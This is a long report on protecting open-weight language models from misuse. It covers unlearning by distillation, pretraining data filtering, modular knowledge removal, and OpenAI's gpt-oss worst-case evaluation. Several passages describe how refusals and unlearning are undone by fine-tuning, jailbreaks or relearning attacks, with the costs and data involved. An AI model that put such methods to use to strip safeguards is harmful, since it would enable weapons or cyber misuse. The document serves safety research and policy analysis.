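Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights can learn only from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs no longer contain any Korean, the student can't learn it, even if the teacher's weights still hold it. A student that starts from the old weights already has the Korean, and training it to imitate the teacher does not push it to discard anything that no longer affects its outputs.

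A developer doesn't have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used as teachers models that had gone through ordinary unlearning methods such as RMU. Students trained from scratch on these models' outputs relearned the unwanted skills far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned them.

The quality of the teacher model limits the quality of the student. In arithmetic, the teacher produced by RMU got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. A teacher trained instead to be maximally uncertain about the unwanted subject got 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student.

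Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model only partly and then repair it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more compute.

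At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. The reduction in labeling may matter more, since the method needs labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires someone to decide which parts of the entire text are dangerous.

Those results come from the small models with artificial tasks. For hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 2B and shrank each weight by a quarter. Under seven kinds of attack, it relearned WMDP biology and computer security more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. But it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers blame too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only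 0.015% of the original training data. That is plausible, but testing it would require paying for the full repair of a large model.

The extra cost could be small for developers that already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, because they could apply unlearning to the large model first. This would not protect the large model if they released its weights too.

### Unlearning in 2026

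Newer methods keep improving on RMU's test scores. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), a method called UUE lowered accuracy on WMDP biology and computer security further than RMU did in two models, Phi 1.5B and Zephyr 7B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. But RMU also did well on these tests, and Łucki and colleagues reversed it with only ten unrelated examples, so a lower score on the same questions does not show that UUE removes more knowledge.

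*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates 13 unlearning methods, criticises methods that change a model's weights for treating its answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs, which protects its general abilities but may only suppress what it shows.

On the evidence so far, the most convincing resistance to relearning comes from rebuilding much of the model, but the clearest demonstrations are on models thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight ones. The compute needed for an attack depends on how many fine-tuning steps it takes and how much compute each step uses. Each step uses more compute in a larger model, but *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports finding no rigorous study of how the number of steps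 changes with model size. A safeguard that holds in a small model could therefore be stronger or weaker in a large one.

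## Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead remove the dangerous text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger scale than earlier public studies. The filtered models come closer to lacking a dangerous capability than models trained to refuse or put through ordinary unlearning.

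### Models that never saw the material

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. They trained one model on all of the data and the others on data from which a filter had removed text about hazardous biology.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Any document containing at least two of them goes to the second stage, a small classifier that determines whether the text is about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, which keeps the amount of computing low. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

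The strong version of the filter discarded every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. The weaker version used the classifier in the second phase and removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but found that many of these were too easy to guess. Three language models that saw only the four answer options picked the right one 50–55% of the time. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way. They also ran a second test in which the model sees each option separately, and the option to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

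| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filters removed about half of the knowledge that the first test measures and nearly all of what the second measures, once scores are corrected for guessing. The remainder on the first test could be knowledge the filters missed, or skill at answering multiple-choice questions that filtering did not remove.

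The researchers trained even the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the full set of biology questions, whereas the largest Llama model scored 85%. They could not easily have trained it much further. Their contract for pretraining compute cost $476,000, and co-author Stella Biderman said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that few academic or non-profit groups can afford such work. She called the companies that can afford it "incredibly secretive" about their own pretraining.

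### What it takes to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. They report that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, lasting more than ten times longer than the best post-training safeguards they tested.

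Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, give a conflicting account of how much the attack achieved in the same experiment. They interpret the results as showing that up to 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text, quickly lost its protection. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had also undone RMU's protection, but the filtered models had no hidden knowledge for it to uncover.

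Undoing filtering differs from undoing refusal training much more in the data it requires than in its cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 305-million-token runs costs about $50 in computing. That is ten times the estimate for editing refusals out of a model ten times larger, but only a quarter of what Lermen and colleagues spent on removing refusals by fine-tuning in 2023. Undoing filtering takes thousands of specialist documents containing the knowledge the attacker lacks, while undoing refusal training requires no dangerous information.

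O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand, so they expect data to be the main obstacle. Based on WMDP's cost, they suggest that a good collection of dangerous text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That cost is only a rough guide, because it also covers writing and checking the questions, and because the papers used in the attack were published research. Truly dangerous instructions may be harder to find, or an attacker may need fewer of them.

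In another experiment, this recovery closely resembled learning for the first time. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, leaving out the biology articles for some of them. They then fine-tuned these filtered models on biology until they predicted it as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. This took 85 million tokens of biology, or 92 million when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU needed 13 million. The unfiltered text contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the filtered models needed more than 60% of that amount and the unlearned model less than 10%.

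By that measure, filtering comes close to removing a capability, but an absent capability can still be cheap to add. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, withholding all viral proteins and their close relatives. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and made the largest ones worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, but left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored average performance for less than $80 in computing, even in the largest model, using under half a percent as many tokens as pretraining. The sequences are public, so an attacker could get them for almost nothing. The researchers had expected larger models to recover from less data. Larger models learned faster, but filtering had left them further behind, so recovery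 cost more overall.

### Making filtering stronger

Filtering whole documents is crude, since a dangerous sentence can sit in a harmless article. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They express the effect as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, $\ell$ is its average prediction error on medical text, and $C_0(\ell)$ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token filtering, so the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

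Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that a model must know a subject to recognise and decline questions about it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

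| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

At 6,000 tokens a paper, roughly the average in O'Brien and colleagues' collection, the largest model needed about 17 papers to catch up with the unfiltered model after filtering alone, and 350 after suppression. Seventeen papers is about 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment. The gap may be partly due to differences in what the models were tested on. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so a little training on the style of journal articles could help a filtered model match it on medical papers.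 Shilov and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of article that the unfiltered model had trained on. Estimates of how much text it takes to undo a filter therefore mean little without the test used to define success.

Companies have published less about filtering in their own models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a one-third reduction in measured knowledge after correcting for guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

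Chen and colleagues also found that good labels are hard to get. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. The model trained on the text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

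### Confining knowledge to parts that can be cut out

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in full. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit this by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved part changed. On some of the other text, the researchers switched that part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

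The method works well even when some labels are missing. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved part specialises in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too. In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after the stricter filter. The method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general knowledge.

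Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. A layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the shared core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. In their main experiment, virology text always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time. Other modules covered cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so a single training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of subjects.

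With 800 million parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. Its error on the unwanted subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model's error matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through. GRAM performed about as well as filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in the Deep Ignorance test.

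Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes these results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering a fact out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all answered well. A search tool could supply the same information. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

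The researchers note that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for looking up one fact, but less so for reading a hundred papers, reconciling them and working out why an experiment failed, which a capable model could do much faster than a novice. O'Brien later wrote on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution.

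Filtering also seems to do little about how a model tends to behave. Other teams had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these projects and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They hypothesise that a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything almost anywhere, because neither requires precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

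### Skills without a separate body of text

Skill at breaking into computers is harder to filter out than knowledge of biological viruses. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and test its guesses. It can learn these skills from ordinary software. A filter could remove published attacks and hacking tutorials, but the model would still learn to program. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned much of how to escape check from the rest of the game, and a strong programming model might similarly infer much of what the tutorials would have taught it.

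Roland and colleagues trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on security research papers and measured how well the model predicted more such papers. A model could become bad at predicting papers and still be good at finding flaws in code, so this test does not show whether that skill can be separated out. Both Roland's team and Anthropic acknowledge that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

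A recent release suggests that a model's cyber skill can change a lot without any change to the pretraining text. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from ...". Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai called the new cyber capabilities "emergent", which suggests that they grew out of training for better coding.

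The further training may have drawn out an ability that the base model already had, or built a new one through practice. If the ability already existed, filtering the pretraining text might have weakened it. Testing this would require giving the same further training to a base model that had never seen hacking material. If practice at coding built the ability, the developer would have to cut some of that practice to weaken it, and would lose some of the coding skill that customers want.

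### The cost to legitimate work

Even in biology, where filtering works best, the boundary between dangerous and harmless material is blurred. O'Brien and colleagues' word list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". In their harder test, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false positives. The classifier is meant to keep some of these in the training data. Chen and colleagues likewise found that when they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology.

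Suppression has a similar side effect. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, it damaged performance on medical questions about three times as much as filtering alone. It also did about a third more damage to performance on biology questions, which the method was supposed to preserve. If the target were real weapons knowledge, the neighbouring subjects would include vaccine research and outbreak monitoring.

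The overlap is even greater in computer security, because a defender has to understand a flaw to repair it. A model that could not recognise an exploitable bug would be less useful both to attackers and to the people who maintain the software.

Modules would ease this conflict for a company that runs the model itself, because the company could switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. A developer that publishes the weights has to choose once for all users, either leaving the module in for anyone to use or deleting it for everyone, including vaccine researchers.

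## OpenAI's gpt-oss and release tests with safeguards removed

OpenAI faced this one-time choice in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single specialised chip, while the smaller has 21 billion and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. OpenAI had trained both to refuse harmful requests, but it did not rely on those refusals when deciding whether to publish. Its researchers removed the refusals from the larger model, tried to make it as dangerous as they could, and tested the result.

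### Assuming that the attacker succeeds

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that these refusal rates describe the released version, which a determined attacker would modify first. They therefore modified gpt-oss themselves, as such an attacker would. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

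OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general tests. OpenAI then trained the model further in biology and computer security. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because the model was not close to a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It calls the worrying level "High" capability. A model reaches this level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In computer security, a model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating a whole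 attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to High in either subject, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

For the first question, the researchers compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. If the modified gpt-oss is less capable than o3, it should be below High too. This reasoning works only if the tests rank models by how dangerous they are. For the biology tests, the researchers also used a version of o3 without refusals, so that refusals didn't hide what either model could do.

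### Biology

OpenAI gave the models five sets of biology questions and compared their scores with those of people, mostly scientists with doctorates in the field.

| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
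| Problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | Below |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. The same model did better than the experts once it had further training and no longer refused. This test is the closest of the five to real misuse.

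The last two rows show a limit in the model's ability rather than an effect of refusals. Even after training aimed at this weakness, the model was worse than the experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues found the modified model only one point ahead of o3 on the multiple-choice questions and behind it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, its average was about the same as o3's. OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before. The results therefore place gpt-oss close to o3, which was below the High threshold, but do not establish how far below it o3 was.

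### Computer security

The original gpt-oss never refused any of the computer security tests, so its safety training masked almost no capability in this area. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" contests, in which a competitor exploits a flaw in a program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level contests, extra training raised the model's score by less than the margin of error and left it three percentage points behind o3. The other tests were five simulated computer networks, and no model, including o3, broke into any of them without help.

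A contest counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. This matters because a real attacker can also try again. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{12} \approx 72\%$$

Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the problems in the professional contests. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program on a private machine, but on a live system the attacker would probably be detected.

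Most of the failures came from weaknesses in carrying out long tasks and had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Newer models have fewer of these weaknesses. In August 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues had evaluated was well below High in computer security. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new closed model had reached Critical, the level above High, and could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safe result for one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, although the new model's abilities don't make the copies of gpt-oss any more capable.

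### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond the risk from existing tools. If the modified model scores $c$ on a test of dangerous capability and the best model already available to download scores $b$, the absolute risk depends on $c$ and the marginal risk on $c-b$.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on published procedures, and within the margin of error of all three on the written questions. It had a clear lead only on unpublished procedures. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly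 advance the frontier.

The comparison was biased against gpt-oss, which makes that conclusion more convincing. The researchers had trained gpt-oss to be dangerous and let it search the web, but they used the other three models as published, with jailbreaks to get past refusals and mostly without web search. An attacker could improve those models too, so the true value of $b$ was probably higher than the measured value.

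DeepSeek R1 was the strongest rival when SecureBio ran its tests, and the modified gpt-oss beat it by about 3 to 5 points. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss therefore fell within a few weeks, although the model was no less capable.

The case for judging a release this way is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can download an equally useful one, but still deprives everyone else of the benefits. OpenAI expects open-weight models to be especially useful for health care in places where cost and privacy matter, and gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations.

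Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it. But that seems at least as good a reason to give absolute risk more weight.

A more serious objection is that many small steps add up. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test, that models become seriously dangerous at 60, and that every developer considers an advance of 3 points too small to matter. After $n$ releases the best score can be as high as

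$$b_n = b_0 + 3n$$

After seven releases that each add 3 points, the score has risen from 40 to 61. Each developer correctly found only a small difference from the previous release, but together the releases crossed the threshold. A gain of 3 points is not exaggerated, since it is at the low end of the lead that SecureBio measured over DeepSeek R1.

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so with its first question. The High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a series of releases by other companies cannot raise it. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the seventh release even though the step was small.

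OpenAI's fixed limit has an exception. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, the *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in that area. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

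The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI to be more careful than the least careful capable developer. If that developer has published an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove, the condition requires very little. Most of the protection then comes from the judgement about overall risk, which is also a judgement of marginal risk and is open to the same objection.

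Two models with the same score can also pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune and how often it invents facts, neither of which $c-b$ measures. A model that runs on an ordinary computer makes the same knowledge available to more people. But without web search, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in a test of short factual answers, which would make it unreliable for anything that requires precision.

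### What the test could not cover

A worst-case test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, similar to the cost of the original training run. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with the same money but better data or a better method might get further. Wallace and colleagues describe their own training data as small and patchy. Their computer security data, for instance, included many code-breaking puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software.

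They also used simple tools. Other researchers had already found that models can get better at hacking when software helps them track their progress or hands parts of a task to other copies of the model. Such tools keep improving, and people can attach them to a model published years earlier. The *Preparedness Framework* therefore treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and commits OpenAI to testing again as techniques improve. If a later test of gpt-oss gave a bad result, OpenAI could only warn people.

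The researchers did not use further pretraining to teach the model new facts, although OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from its pretraining text and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology collections. To see whether this reduction had left a gap in the model's knowledge that an attacker could fill, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models performed about equally well in biology.

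Wallace and colleagues take this to suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting the biology documents back. It suggests at least as strongly that reducing the number of biology documents does little to reduce a model's knowledge of biology. Halving the number leaves many documents that contain the same facts, whereas the filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested was meant to remove the dangerous subject entirely. Wallace and colleagues still say that their test may have underestimated the worst case, partly because an attacker could do more pretraining, including on the documents that OpenAI's filter had removed.

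OpenAI changed parts of its method after outside review. It shared an early draft and unpublished details with SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, and answered their questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. As a result, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created the test with unpublished procedures, whose answers no model could have seen online.

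OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations, including one to use stronger supporting software in all the tests. It had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain. The reviewers advised on the method, and OpenAI made the decision to publish.

### Other open-weight developers

The developers of competing models had published nothing similar to OpenAI's test. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta reported that it had assessed whether its Llama models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a short safety test, in which the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1 or its other models.

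This was the case in 2025, though companies may run tests they never publish. The lack of published results also affects judgements of marginal risk, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models whose worst-case capability nobody had publicly measured. If one of those models could have reached High with the right training, gpt-oss would have looked harmless beside it, and the comparison would not have shown that an existing model was already dangerous.

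### When safeguards count towards release

OpenAI applies the same two-step procedure to all its most capable models. It first measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software and, if the company intends to publish the weights, with fine-tuning. Publishing the weights of a model already available as a service can also require a new assessment, because it can invalidate the old one.

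If the model is below High, OpenAI can release it without special safeguards against these dangers, and it published gpt-oss on this basis. If the model reaches High, OpenAI may still release it, provided that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework states that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. In this report's terms, a developer may mask a dangerous capability but must measure it first. OpenAI notes that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel a practice in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

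The framework describes three kinds of argument that a company could make for its safeguards against malicious users:

- **Robustness.** The model refuses harmful requests, and jailbreaks do not get past the refusals.
- **Monitoring.** When the model does help, people or automated systems notice and stop the user before the harm becomes too great.
- **Trusted access.** Only people who are unlikely to cause severe harm can use the model.

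None of these works well for an open-weight model, so an open-weight developer following these rules would have to show that the capability was below High or find a safeguard in the weights that survived deliberate attempts to remove it. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at the same pace, and that developers will need new methods to keep releasing them safely.

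A closed model would be in the same position if it were stolen. The framework requires strong security for any model with High capability, starting during development. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards against misuse and loss of control before the company decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical capability required it to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. Unlike the gpt-oss decision, which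 depended on a capability being too weak to matter, the Astra decision depends on safeguards holding back a capability that OpenAI says the model has.

The standard for those safeguards is largely a matter of judgement, which reduces the protection that a fixed capability threshold gives. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 text as clearly better than its predecessor, but says the sections on safeguards mostly do not specify how much assurance the company needs, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

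OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to write a structured argument about risk before continuing certain kinds of large training runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the company's protections as alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment is part of the weights, so a published or stolen copy would come without the other three.

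### European and Californian requirements

The law now requires some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU's AI Act. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

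The newer document includes the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older one referred to thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand, but a developer can't rely on such monitoring once it has published the weights.

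Under this framework, too, safeguards can help a model qualify for release. OpenAI estimates the "residual risk" that remains with safeguards in place and does not release the model if that risk is too high. It must consider how it will distribute the model when choosing safeguards. Read strictly, this requirement should prevent a developer from counting a filter as a safeguard if users of an open-weight model can switch it off.

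OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For a model like gpt-oss, one such condition would be a new training method that brings out much more of its capability. Developers of open-weight models should consider such conditions before publication.

The same document describes how OpenAI protects "unreleased model weights" from theft. OpenAI encrypts them, keeps detailed records of who uses them, and requires more than one person to approve access. The word "unreleased" excludes open-weight models that are already public, since nobody needs to steal them.

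### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June then led to a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable models.

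Open-weight models appear to fall outside that framework. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported in September that the framework, introduced the month before, calls on major developers to have new models checked before release but does not cover open-source ones. The article is about a start-up that sells a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. It adds that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

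Sun Media does not give a source for the exemption, and outsiders could not easily check it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026) urged the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. If Sun Media's report is right, the exemption covers the models that most need checking before release.

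Six AI companies made broader promises at the White House on 29 September, committing to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

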